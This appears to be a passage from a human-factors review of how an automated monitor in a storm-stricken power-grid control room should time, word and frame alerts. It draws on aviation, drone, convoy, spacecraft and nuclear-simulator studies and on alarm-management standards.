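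The pilots whose alert favoured false alarms were much more accurate at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, scoring 3.38 against 1.89 on a scale where zero means guessing. Their tracking error was also about 11% lower, probably because they could ignore the traffic display until the alert came on. They responded about a second later when the tracking task was easy, but response times did not differ significantly overall.

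Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers should accept more false alarms to avoid misses, but their evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. The two groups took part in separate experiments, and the researchers admit that they cannot fully explain such a large gain in accuracy. Some of it may have come from participants responding later, when the conflicts were easier to see. Their analysis of reliance is also inconsistent. In the results section, they report higher reliance in the group with more false alarms, but in the discussion they report lower reliance in that group.

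Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that professional air traffic controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, and that imperfect automation made their performance significantly worse. They did marginally worse when the automation tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms.

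This evidence doesn't support using the sensitive setting in the storm. About 70% of alerts were real in the pilots' second experiment, and Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about applying their result to systems where that share is well below 50%. It is 27% at the sensitive setting and 62% at the strict one. Wickens and Colcombe also cite evidence that people may keep relying on automation that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Designers therefore can't assume that operators will reduce their reliance on a poor monitor by the right amount.

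### Alerts that show how likely they are

A graded alert, which researchers call a likelihood alert, shows how confident the system is instead of only switching on or off. The operator could respond at once to "probable" and leave "possible" until she has a moment. In the storm, the designer could combine the two settings so that the 10.3 alerts that pass the strict test interrupt her and the 16.5 that pass only the sensitive test go into a list. About 5% of the listed alerts would be real. If she checked them all, she would still spend 53.6 minutes an hour on alerts, but she could choose when to spend 33 of those minutes.

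Experiments on graded alerts have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe gave each pilot a graded alert on one day and an ordinary one on the other. The graded version added an amber border, or the spoken words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. It brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with the graded alert, and pilots responded faster when the tracking was easy but slower when it was hard. In the second, the graded alert made pilots less accurate when the tracking was hard. Wickens and Colcombe also summarise two earlier studies with better results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that graded alerts helped people respond to the alerts when a second task was difficult. St. John and Manes (2002) found that graded alerts improved accuracy in a visual search, but their participants had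 no second task.

The counts in the paper suggest that the pilots gained so little partly because they had an extra category to interpret and little reason to treat it differently. The middle grade, "maybe", covered ten real conflicts and 11 harmless aircraft in the first experiment and ten of each in the second. Since about half of all the aircraft were conflicts anyway, this grade gave the pilots almost no information. The top grade was right 81% of the time in the first experiment, compared with 78% for the ordinary alert, and was no more accurate than the ordinary alert in the second. The storm's two grades would be right 62% and 5% of the time, a far wider gap, but no experiment here shows that operators would make good use of it.

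Grading by likelihood alone would give the hospital's transformer (A), with a probability of 0.3, a lower grade than the backup meter (C). The grade used to decide whether to interrupt should therefore come from the score. If the operator also needs to know how certain the finding is, the prompt can show that separately, for example "30% likely; hospital supply at risk".

### Industrial alarm limits

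Designers of industrial control rooms usually start by setting a limit on the number of alarms. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes the two standards as aligned with the guide. ISA-18.2 has some authority because American safety investigators use it as a benchmark, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*.

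The guideline of 300 alarms a day that Bhatt and colleagues cite works out at about 12 an hour, which the trade journal Chemical Engineering also gives as the long-term maximum for one operator. A copy of the same article on a vendor's site, Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, gives typical targets based on the guide and the standards:

| Measure | Target | Take action above |
|---|---|---|
| **Average alarms per hour** | Under 12 | 18 |
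| **Average alarms per ten minutes** | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| **Most alarms in any ten minutes** | 10 or fewer | 10 |
| **Share of time in alarm flood** | Under 1% | 5% |

The strict setting, with 10.3 alerts an hour, stays within the first two targets, while the sensitive setting, with 26.8, exceeds both action limits. The operator's conventional alarms also count towards the same total. A designer should check the figures against the current edition of the guide, which EEMUA (2024) published in November 2024.

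These limits are rules of thumb. exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* quotes ISA-18.2's explanation that they reflect the time an operator needs to detect an alarm, diagnose the problem, respond and confirm that the response worked. This reasoning is sensible, but *Chemical Engineering* notes that the targets still need to be validated by human-factors research. The targets also count all alarms equally, so 11 trivial alarms in an hour would meet the target but 13 that each prevent a blackout would not.

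ISA-18.2 bases its hourly alarm rate on a month of data, and an average over that long can hide short periods of overload. A control room could have four alarms an hour all month, except during one six-hour storm with 100 an hour. Its monthly average would be 4.8 an hour, well under the limit. It would be in flood for 0.8% of the month, which also meets the target. Only the limit on the worst ten minutes would show that the storm overwhelmed the operator. A flood can also continue after the rate drops below ten alarms in ten minutes. In the example in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, it ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

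The standard cautionary example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British regulator HSE, too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

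Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to question the false valve reading and consider the one decision that mattered, whether to shut down, but would not have corrected the reading itself. HSE lists the alarms alongside failures in maintenance, design and emergency procedures, so the accident does not show how much difference a lower alarm rate alone would have made.

Limits on urgent alarms can also fail when engineers all mark their own equipment as urgent. They may have understandable reasons, but the operator can then no longer tell what to answer first. In an engineering dissertation, Hills examined alarm data from two companies and found that the companies assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow. The interruption rule offers some protection, because anyone who wants a high priority for a finding has to defend a probability and a loss.

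### Adjusting the threshold to the operator's load

Unlike a fixed limit, the interruption rule can account for changes in the operator's availability during the night, because c can vary from minute to minute. Suppose c is 1 when she is watching a quiet screen, 5 when she is doing routine work and 20 when she is halfway through switching the load from transformer 3. In the quiet period, even the backup meter, which scores 1.9, is worth mentioning. During the switching, the system still interrupts her about the hospital's transformer, which scores 30, but the rural line, which scores 9, has to wait.

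Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose something similar for cyber defence on submarines. In their scenario, an AI system investigates anomalies on a network of nearly a thousand devices and writes out its reasoning for review by a technician who also tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. Existing systems generally choose which cases to send for review based on risk and the AI's confidence. The proposal adds an estimate of the technician's spare attention.

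The load estimate comes from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, or a torpedo in the water would indicate high load. Training exercises would indicate low load. Conklin and colleagues prefer this data to body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which estimated mental load with over 90% accuracy in laboratory work they cite, but which they consider impractical on a submarine. They also leave out signals that an attacker could influence, because an intruder might raise the estimated load on purpose and so raise the threshold for alerting anyone.

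For each case, the system would then either handle it alone and log the result, ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the reasoning, ask for a full review, or send the case to experts ashore if the submarine can communicate. As the technician's load rises, the system would handle more cases alone.

Conklin and colleagues estimate load and exposure to attack separately. The busiest moments are often the most dangerous, so a threshold based on load alone would suppress alerts just when an attack could do most harm. During a routine communications window, the technician has time to spare but the network is exposed, so the threshold falls. While the crew evades a torpedo with no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low, so the threshold rises for minor alerts. If both are high, the decision to interrupt depends on the importance of the alert and the chance of help from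 ashore.

The same separation makes sense in the storm. Bad weather increases the operator's workload, but it also increases the probability that a fault is real and the damage it could do. A single "storm mode" that raised the threshold would account only for the workload. Suppose the line parallel to the rural line (B) fails, and the extra loss from waiting rises from 10 to 30. B now scores 27, enough to interrupt the operator even during the switching, when the loss from an interruption is 20.

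Conklin and colleagues report no experiment to test this proposal, and they describe its central claim, that data about the surroundings can predict when people review less well, as a hypothesis. Their cut-offs, such as the 15 vessels, need calibration. They also warn that the system could teach a busy technician to approve whatever it decides, so they require a log of every case it handles alone and regular samples for human review. Such checks matter for any monitor that withholds findings below a threshold.

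A utility could test the idea in a simulator before relying on it. Operators would answer the same prompts while managing one, two or three switching jobs, and the designer would check whether their answers became slower or worse as the number of jobs rose. If they did neither, a fixed threshold would be better, since operators could at least learn which prompts it lets through.

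## Choosing what an alert says and where it directs attention

An alert is useless to an operator who already knows about the finding, so the finding scores zero under the interruption rule, however serious it is. A monitor that ranks alerts by severity alone may alert an operator to the biggest fault in the region when she has already been working on it for five minutes.

Suppose the monitor has to announce two faults, one at a hospital and one on a village line. If the operator stays unaware of them, the hospital fault will do 100 units of harm and the village fault will do 20. The hospital phoned the control room two minutes ago, so there is a 5% chance that the operator hasn't heard about its fault. For the village fault, the chance is 90%. Multiplying each harm by the chance that she doesn't know gives 5 for the hospital and 18 for the village, so the monitor announces the village fault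 first. But if a colleague took the hospital's call and the chance that she hasn't heard is actually 30%, the hospital fault scores 30 and should have come first.

Horvitz and Barry tried to model what Mission Control engineers would believe after seeing a given screen. They asked trainers to take the expert's model of the shuttle's engines and delete the distinctions a trainee wouldn't know. The trainers were comfortable doing this, but it took a lot of work. Horvitz and Barry thought the method more promising for teaching than for live missions, where experts made the decisions. The resulting model also describes what a type of person generally knows, whereas choosing an alert during a storm depends on what one person knows at that minute.

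### Predicting how the operator will read a message

People leave out what they expect their listener to supply. The rational speech act model, a theory from linguistics and psychology, describes this mathematically. It starts with a listener who works out what a message refers to:

L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

Here u is the message, p is one thing it might refer to, and ∝ means "in proportion to". S(u | p) is the probability that a speaker who meant p would say u, and P(p) is how strongly the listener expected p beforehand. The listener multiplies these two values for each possible p, then scales the products to add up to 1.

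A considerate speaker, S′, chooses a message by predicting how this listener will read it:

S′(u | p) ∝ exp(α × [log L(p | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is a penalty on the message, for example for its length, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours better messages. A short message is preferable when the listener would understand it almost as well as a long one.

Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, turned this into a planner for a series of alerts. They replaced the cost term with time, since a long alert delays the next one. The planner works in four steps:

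1. For each possible message, use the listener formula to predict how much attention, a, the user will give to each reading on the screen.
2. Update the user's estimated belief in the true value of that reading: new belief = a + (1 − a) × old belief.
3. Add up these beliefs for all the readings that are critical at that moment. The total is the message's reward.
4. Compare every sequence of messages that fits into the available time and choose the one with the highest total reward.

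For example, transformer 5 starts to overheat at 23:10. The operator heard at 22:00 that its cooling fans were faulty, so she thinks there is a 45% chance that it is overheating and a 5% chance that transformer 3 is. If the alert says only "transformer overheating", she gives transformer 5 nine-tenths of her attention (45/50), and her belief that it is overheating rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 94.5%. An operator who missed the briefing gives each transformer a 5% chance and splits her attention equally, so her belief rises only to 52.5%. Naming the transformer in the alert would raise both operators' belief to 100%, a gain of 5.5 points for the first and 47.5 for the second.

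In 800 simulated trials, the planner did better than versions that did not account for the user's knowledge or that chose one alert at a time. Accounting for the user's beliefs helped most when the simulated user already knew about many of the problems. In the simulation, the planner had perfect information about what the user knew and what would happen next.

### Four drones and limited time to speak

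Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested the planner on people. Participants watched a grid of 24 numbers, six for each of four drones, including battery level, altitude and wind speed. In each scene, three or four numbers became critical, and participants had to click on them. The screen used no colours or flashing, so participants could find these numbers only by reading the grid or understanding a voice assistant.

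Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and had seven slots for speech. A full alert, such as "drone 3, battery low", took three slots. A shortened alert, such as "battery low", took two, and a beep took one. Neither assistant had time to announce every problem in full.

The researchers recruited 120 people online and kept 114 after checks on data quality. Of these, 58 worked with the planner and 56 with a baseline assistant. The baseline announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. Everyone completed the same 20 scenes, each preceded by a briefing about some of the problems to come. The briefings were short in ten scenes, covering 10 of 35 problems, and fuller in the other ten, covering 26 of 35.

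Two of the scenes with short briefings show how the assistants differed:

| Problems in the scene | Planner's alerts | Baseline's alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 battery (in the briefing), drone 2 no-fly zone, drone 2 distance | Silence; drone 2 no-fly zone; drone 2 distance | Drone 1 battery; drone 2 no-fly zone; beep |
| Drone 2 rotor (in the briefing), drone 3 rotor, drone 4 wind speed, drone 4 distance | Rotor; drone 4 distance; wind speed | Drone 2 rotor; drone 3 rotor; beep |

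In the first scene, the planner skipped the problem that participants already expected. In the second, it used the single word "rotor" to report two failures, which left time to mention both problems on drone 4.

| | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems detected, all scenes** | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| **Detected after a short briefing** | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| **Detected after a fuller briefing** | 85.7% | 82.4% |
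| **Announced, if not in the briefing** | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| **Announced, if in the briefing** | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| **Late problems announced** | 83.2% | 0% |
| **Late problems detected** | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The difference in detection was significant overall and after a short briefing, but not after a fuller one. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, expecting well-briefed people to gain most because they could understand the shortest alerts. The pattern also differed from the one in the simulations. Well-briefed people found most of the problems whichever assistant they used. People with a short briefing depended on the assistant to point problems out, and the baseline often ran out of time before doing so.

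Participants understood the shortened alerts well. Their first click was right 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% expected if they had relied on the words alone. Some of that accuracy came from reading the numbers on the screen, but even after allowing for those numbers, the odds that participants clicked first on a reading were 58% higher if they had already believed it to be critical. By the end of a scene, they had found a correct problem after 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones.

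Shortened alerts took 1.1 seconds less to say. Participants needed about 0.6 seconds longer after the alert ended to find the right reading, but they found it about half a second sooner, counting from the start of the alert. They were less successful when one alert covered several problems, and when an alert could refer to two, they found both only 70% of the time.

Participants rated the planner helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the baseline, and did not report finding the task more demanding. One participant enjoyed working out the missing words, while another felt that partial answers slowed them down.

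### What the drone study can and can't support

The planner differed from the baseline in what it mentioned, when it spoke and how it worded its alerts, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. The planner helped most in the ten scenes with short briefings, and the list of alerts shows that in seven of them it didn't shorten the wording. It mostly named problems in full and skipped some that the briefing had covered, so a designer could probably get much of the benefit by copying only those two behaviors. Testing this would require a third assistant that announces unfamiliar problems first and always names them in full.

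The striking result for late problems comes from only six of the 70 problems in the study, five of which the planner announced. The planner also works from a complete forecast of the scene, so it can save time for a problem that hasn't happened yet. A real storm monitor has no such forecast. It would have to estimate how much time to save, and would sometimes stay silent to save time for a problem that never came.

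Das and colleagues also gave every participant the same briefing for a given scene, so the scenes with short briefings had different problems from the scenes with fuller ones. The participants were online recruits, not trained operators, and they worked for about 40 minutes. Both assistants were always truthful, so the study doesn't show whether people would still interpret short alerts so readily after a run of false ones. The planner treated all critical problems as equally important. In a control room, it would need to weigh how unaware the operator is of each problem against the harm that problem could do, as in the example of the hospital and the village.

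After each scene, participants marked which readings they believed were critical. Those who had worked with the planner had caught more problems, but their markings were not clearly more accurate. Their average error was 0.020 lower, compared with a typical error of about 0.285, and the confidence interval ran from 0.089 lower to 0.048 higher. One participant wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". The researchers can't tell whether people never formed an overall picture or formed one and lost it.

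For a control room, this means an operator could answer every prompt correctly and still be unable to brief the next operator or explain her decisions to an investigator. A display that preserves the overall picture may help during the shift. For handover and review, the system should also log each problem, the alert's exact wording and time, and the operator's response. The log should include problems the system didn't announce because it classified them as already known to her. She can't report those omissions herself, and the next operator may not know about the problems at all.

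### Cues for changes the operator hasn't looked at

An operator's gaze gives a more recent clue to what she knows than a briefing she may have received hours ago. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used an eye tracker to decide when to draw someone's attention to a change.

The participants were 25 students, most with military training, who commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy. They followed three surveillance drones and other information on three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display. When something critical changed, such as the loss of a drone, the system waited three seconds. It then showed a warning message, changed a colour or made a box blink, but only if the participant hadn't yet looked at the relevant area.

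Each participant completed one mission with the cues and one without, in varying order. Each mission's score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), completion time (35%), and the number of late air strikes that the participant reported (15%). Scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the gain appeared only among participants who started without them. Those who started with the cues scored about the same on both missions.

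One possible explanation is that the cues and the practice from a first mission raised scores by about the same amount. People who got the cues second would then benefit from both in their second mission, while for people who got them first, losing the cues would cancel the benefit of practice. Alternatively, cues may help only people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues recommend a study with separate groups, which would remove the effect of practice between missions.

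With the cues, participants looked at the bar that showed the convoy's health for a median of 13 seconds, compared with 19 seconds without them. Each look was also shorter. Both effects were moderate to large (r = 0.41 for total time and r = 0.52 for the length of each look). The researchers suggest that participants checked the bar more in the mission without cues because the convoy was doing worse. These two differences were the only significant results among 16 comparisons of gaze, and chance alone would produce about one.

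The cues didn't make people significantly quicker to decide after an interruption. The median time for complex decisions fell from 11 seconds to 7, but the times varied so much that the drop could easily be due to chance.

In interviews, 88% of participants reported not noticing the cues. The researchers take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used the information without being aware of it. But the interviewers asked whether participants had noticed any difference between the two missions, and someone could have read every warning message without realising that the other mission had none. Several participants did describe the messages, and one reported moving drones sooner because of them.

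The sample came mainly from one university and included only 23 people with complete data. The score is not an established measure of human performance. The cues appeared in a small part of one screen, so participants could miss them while looking elsewhere. The researchers are now testing sound as well.

Where an operator looks is an imperfect guide to what she knows. She may look straight at "Line 7, loading 112%" while thinking about transformer 3, and the system then gives no cue when she needs one. Or she may know about the overload from a phone call without having looked at all, in which case a cue after a few seconds does little harm. The delay before the cue should also suit the decision. Three seconds may be right when a convoy is driving into range of a missile, but an operator with seven minutes to decide can have half a minute to find the problem herself.

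### Highlighting learned from simulated gaze

A designer can let software learn when a highlight is worthwhile instead of fixing a delay in advance. Klößner, Belo and colleagues did this in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) for a screen showing four drones with eight readings each. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward.

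The program was trained with a simulated user. At each step, the drones' readings changed and the program chose which ones to highlight. A model of human gaze then predicted where the user might look, and the simulator used those predictions to pick the one reading the user looked at. This corrected the user's belief about that reading, but beliefs about the others grew out of date.

The program lost points at each step for each false belief the user held, weighted by importance. A rotor failure had a weight of 100 and the distance to a drone's destination a weight of 1. The program also lost 500 points per step for each highlight. It lost 100 points for each step the user believed a stopped rotor was turning, so a one-step highlight was worthwhile only if it corrected that belief more than five steps sooner. This is the interruption rule again, except that the program has to learn how much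 a highlight helps.

In one example, drone 3 was flying in dangerous wind just as its failed rotor started working again. The program highlighted the rotor because the simulated user still believed it was broken, whereas a system that ranked problems by severity would have highlighted the wind. The user happened to look at the wind first and then at the rotor. The program then removed the highlight, even though the wind was still dangerous.

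In other cases, the program failed to highlight a reading when it probably should have. Klößner and colleagues explain that if the gaze model predicts that a user is unlikely to look at a highlight, the program learns not to show it. That could leave users without help on the changes they find hardest to notice. The program also highlights too little if the penalty of 500 is too high, and distracts the user with needless highlights if it is too low.

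Small changes in the reward can produce behaviour the designer didn't want. While developing their planner, Das and colleagues tried rewarding it for how much each alert improved the user's beliefs. The planner began to announce problems before they became critical, because doing so counted as a larger improvement. The researchers dropped that reward, partly because such alerts could damage operators' trust.

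The gaze model was trained on data from real people watching a similar screen, but the February 2026 paper reports only preliminary results on how the highlighting program behaved with simulated users. It lists tests with real users as a next step. The simulator gives the program the user's exact beliefs, whereas in a control room the program would have to infer them from eye-tracking data. The convoy study raises the same difficulty, because people can look at information without understanding it.

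### One alert for two operators

At 23:10, the monitor detects that transformer 5 at Harbour substation is overheating. The transformer will trip at 23:20 and cut off 6,000 customers. Moving its load to transformer 6 takes three minutes, so the operator has until 23:17 to decide. Transformer 4, the usual backup, is out for maintenance. One operator heard about transformer 5's faulty fans and the maintenance at the 22:00 briefing. Another came on shift at 23:00 and missed the briefing.

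| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| **Original alarm** | "Harbour T5 oil temp high 104°C. Fan fail. T4 out of service." |
| **For the briefed operator** | "Harbour transformer 5 is overheating. Decide by 23:17: move its load to transformer 6, disconnect 2,000 customers, or let it trip." |
| **For the unbriefed operator** | "Harbour transformer 5 is overheating because its fans have failed. It will trip at 23:20 and cut off 6,000 customers. Transformer 4 is out for maintenance. Decide by 23:17: move its load to transformer 6, disconnect 2,000 customers, or let it trip." |

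Both rewritten alerts name the transformer, the deadline and the options. The briefed operator's version leaves out only the background, which she can open if she has forgotten it.

A system that followed the drone planner more closely might tell the briefed operator only "transformer overheating". Suppose it mistakenly sends that alert to the operator who arrived at 23:00. She heard on her way in that transformer 3 had nearly tripped earlier in the evening, so she thinks there is a 45% chance that transformer 3 is overheating and a 5% chance that transformer 5 is. By the listener formula, she gives transformer 5 only a tenth of her attention, and her belief that it is overheating rises to 14.5%. The system estimates her belief at 94.5%. She starts moving load off transformer 3, while the system treats the problem as dealt with at transformer 5, the one that is overheating.

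The short wording isn't worth that risk. In the drone study it saved 1.1 seconds, which mattered in a 17-second scene. But if a misunderstanding takes up four of the operator's seven minutes, the short wording saves time overall only if it causes fewer than about one extra misunderstanding in 200 alerts. The drone participants failed to find the right problem after 4.7% of shortened alerts and 2.1% of full ones, a difference of about one failure in 40 alerts.

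A briefing doesn't guarantee that the operator knows something, either. In the drone study, participants' answers just before the scene started showed that they remembered the fuller briefing in only 88% of trials. After an hour of storm work, an operator could easily have forgotten one faulty fan.

When the system is unsure whether the operator already knows the information, it should send the full version of the alert. Reading what she already knows takes only a few seconds, but leaving out something she doesn't know could result in the loss of the transformer. The system should also check its estimate of what she knows against what she does. If she hasn't chosen an option by 23:14, it should send the full alert again, even if the log shows that she attended the briefing.

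## Choosing between status, recommendation and command

Both alerts about transformer 5 gave the operator options without recommending one. The storm operator's 21:15 decision about line 7 shows what a recommendation or a command would change.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| **Status** | "Line 6 is out. Line 7 is at 112% and will disconnect at 21:26. Marsh substation was at 78% of capacity at 20:50. Decide by 21:22: reroute through Marsh, disconnect 8,000 customers, or wait for line 6." |
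| **Recommendation** | The same text, followed by "Advice: reroute through Marsh, which has room for the extra load." |
| **Command** | "Reroute line 7 through Marsh." |

If Marsh has room, the command is the quickest to read and leads to the right action. But suppose the load at Marsh has risen to 95% since 20:50, so the extra power would overload it. With the status version, the operator has to work out whether Marsh has room, and she may notice that the load figure is 25 minutes old. The recommendation includes the same figure but gives her a reason not to check whether Marsh has room. The command contains nothing that could make her doubt it.

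### What wrong advice does to decisions

In an early experiment on identifying aircraft, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people either information about an aircraft's status or a recommendation. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two later experiments with similar results. In the first, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice built up on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for largely opposite responses, and pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. (Since it gave the diagnosis as well, it was closer to a recommendation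 than to a bare command.)

Correct information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was larger with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Pilots followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

In their second experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared an aid that organised information with three that helped to choose an action in a military command task. Correct advice from any of them improved decisions. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than with no aid, and the drop was largest when the aid named a single best option.

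Manzey and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own that doesn't fit this pattern. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which could develop nine faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. The students had to identify each fault, order the right repair and keep the air safe in the meantime. One group of 14 worked without help. The second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The third group's aid also listed what to do, and the fourth group's aid carried out the whole response once the student confirmed it. The researchers told all three aided groups that the aid was imperfect and to check its diagnoses.

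The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one. While the aids were correct, the students who had them identified nearly every fault, compared with 91% for the unaided group. The wrong diagnosis then misled six of the 14 students who had only a diagnosis, seven of those who also had a list of actions, and five of those whose aid carried out the actions for them. Only one of the 14 unaided students got that fault wrong. The aids clearly caused mistakes, but the differences between them were not significant, and only a very large difference would have been significant in groups this small.

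The task may also explain why advice made so little difference. Each diagnosis matched one repair on the menu, so a student who accepted the diagnosis had already chosen the repair. A status display protects the operator only if she still has to work out what to do about the state it shows. In a control room, "Line 7 needs relief through Marsh" is effectively an instruction, even though it is worded as a description.

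All of these aids were conventional software with a small set of messages. An AI monitor that writes its own reasons for a recommendation could be safer if those reasons help operators spot its mistakes, or more dangerous if they make a wrong recommendation convincing. The older experiments can't show which effect is larger, so a utility would have to test its own monitor with its own operators.

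### Degrees of automation

Researchers often place aids like these on a scale called the *degree of automation*. The usual version divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises as an aid takes on later stages or does more within a stage. A status display stops after the second stage, while recommendations and commands reach the third.

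In 2014, Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, where +1 means that performance always rose with the degree of automation and −1 means that it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In the six experiments that compared aids that analyse information with aids that choose an action, the average correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down.

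The −0.90 is a weaker reason to stop at status displays than it seems. It describes what happens when a breakdown removes the aid, but a designer considering a recommendation has more reason to worry about wrong advice. At least two of the six experiments, including the one on icing, contributed no result on breakdowns.

The life-support experiment, also one of the six, suggests that the important distinction may instead be between aids that inform or advise and aids that act. In the final session, the students worked without their aids. Those who had received only diagnoses or advice kept the oxygen level steadier than before they had the aid, presumably because they had been practising. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than before. Manual skill seems to have suffered when the aid made the repairs, but not visibly when it only gave diagnoses or advice.

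Critics also doubt whether the meta-analysis applies to experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four give little support for the predicted pattern. They also tested the pattern with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that the crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the reverse of the prediction, and that they performed no worse when something failed.

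Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment tested a failure of the plant, not of the automation. A valve stuck open, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. In the storm, the equivalent would be tripping a line while the monitor works correctly, when the question is what happens if the monitor is wrong about the line. They add that the test of situation awareness measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect extends to complex workplaces.

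Their objection about the valve is persuasive, but it only removes one piece of evidence against the effect. The case for caution about recommendations therefore depends mainly on the icing and command experiments, which tested wrong advice directly.

Even if the effect is real, the scale is a poor guide to designing a whole system. Jamieson and Skraaning quote an American aviation report on airlines that built their policies around fixed levels of automation. Several of the airlines abandoned the levels after some experience, because pilots switch autopilot features on and off separately, in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. Control room decisions are similarly varied. An operator may need a command for one decision and a status display for another ten minutes later, so the designer should choose separately for each type of decision on the list.

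### Commands when seconds remain

When a mid-air collision threatens, airline pilots obey commands that come without reasons, because reading the reasons would take too long. TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first draws the pilots' attention to the other aircraft on a display. If the two aircraft keep converging, it announces a vertical manoeuvre such as "climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before they would be closest. The pilots have about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other to descend.

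Commands suit this case because the system only has to choose between sending the aircraft up or down. Engineers can test the logic in enormous numbers of simulated encounters before it is used in flight. The crew often can't check the command, especially at night, and trying to do so would use up the time they need to follow it. If the command was unnecessary, the aircraft has usually moved only a few hundred feet and can return.

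Rerouting line 7 is a different kind of decision. The grid can be in countless states, the operator has seven minutes, she can phone Marsh to check its load, and a mistake could black out a second area.

A command also works only if everyone knows whose commands take priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already started down, and they continued when the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

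Either command alone could have prevented the collision. One aircraft would have passed above the other if both crews had followed TCAS, and the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The controller's screen did not show the TCAS commands, so he didn't know that he was contradicting one. German investigators also found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

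Two conflicting commands are especially hard to resolve when neither includes a reason. If the monitor displays a command to reroute through Marsh and a neighbouring control room phones the storm operator to tell her to keep Marsh clear, she can only choose which to obey. If she also has the reasons for each (78% at 20:50 from the monitor, 95% now from the control room), she can see which instruction is based on better information. Before a utility allows any command, it needs a written order of priority, and everyone who can give a conflicting instruction needs to see the command when it appears.

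### Showing what the advice depends on

If an interface gives recommendations, showing the facts they depend on can reduce the harm from wrong ones. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which 17 participants had to reassign surveillance aircraft and other reconnaissance equipment at short notice. They worked by hand, with an aid that recommended a plan, or with an aid that also showed the state of factors affecting the recommendation's reliability. The aids were right 80% of the time. Correct recommendations led to better coverage than planning by hand. Wrong ones reduced performance, but by less when participants could see the factors affecting reliability.

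The benefit was partial and the sample was small, but the idea is easy to apply. For line 7, the advice depends on the load at Marsh, so the most important contextual factor is the age of the load reading. The wind speed at Marsh may be just as easy to display, but it would not help the operator judge the advice.

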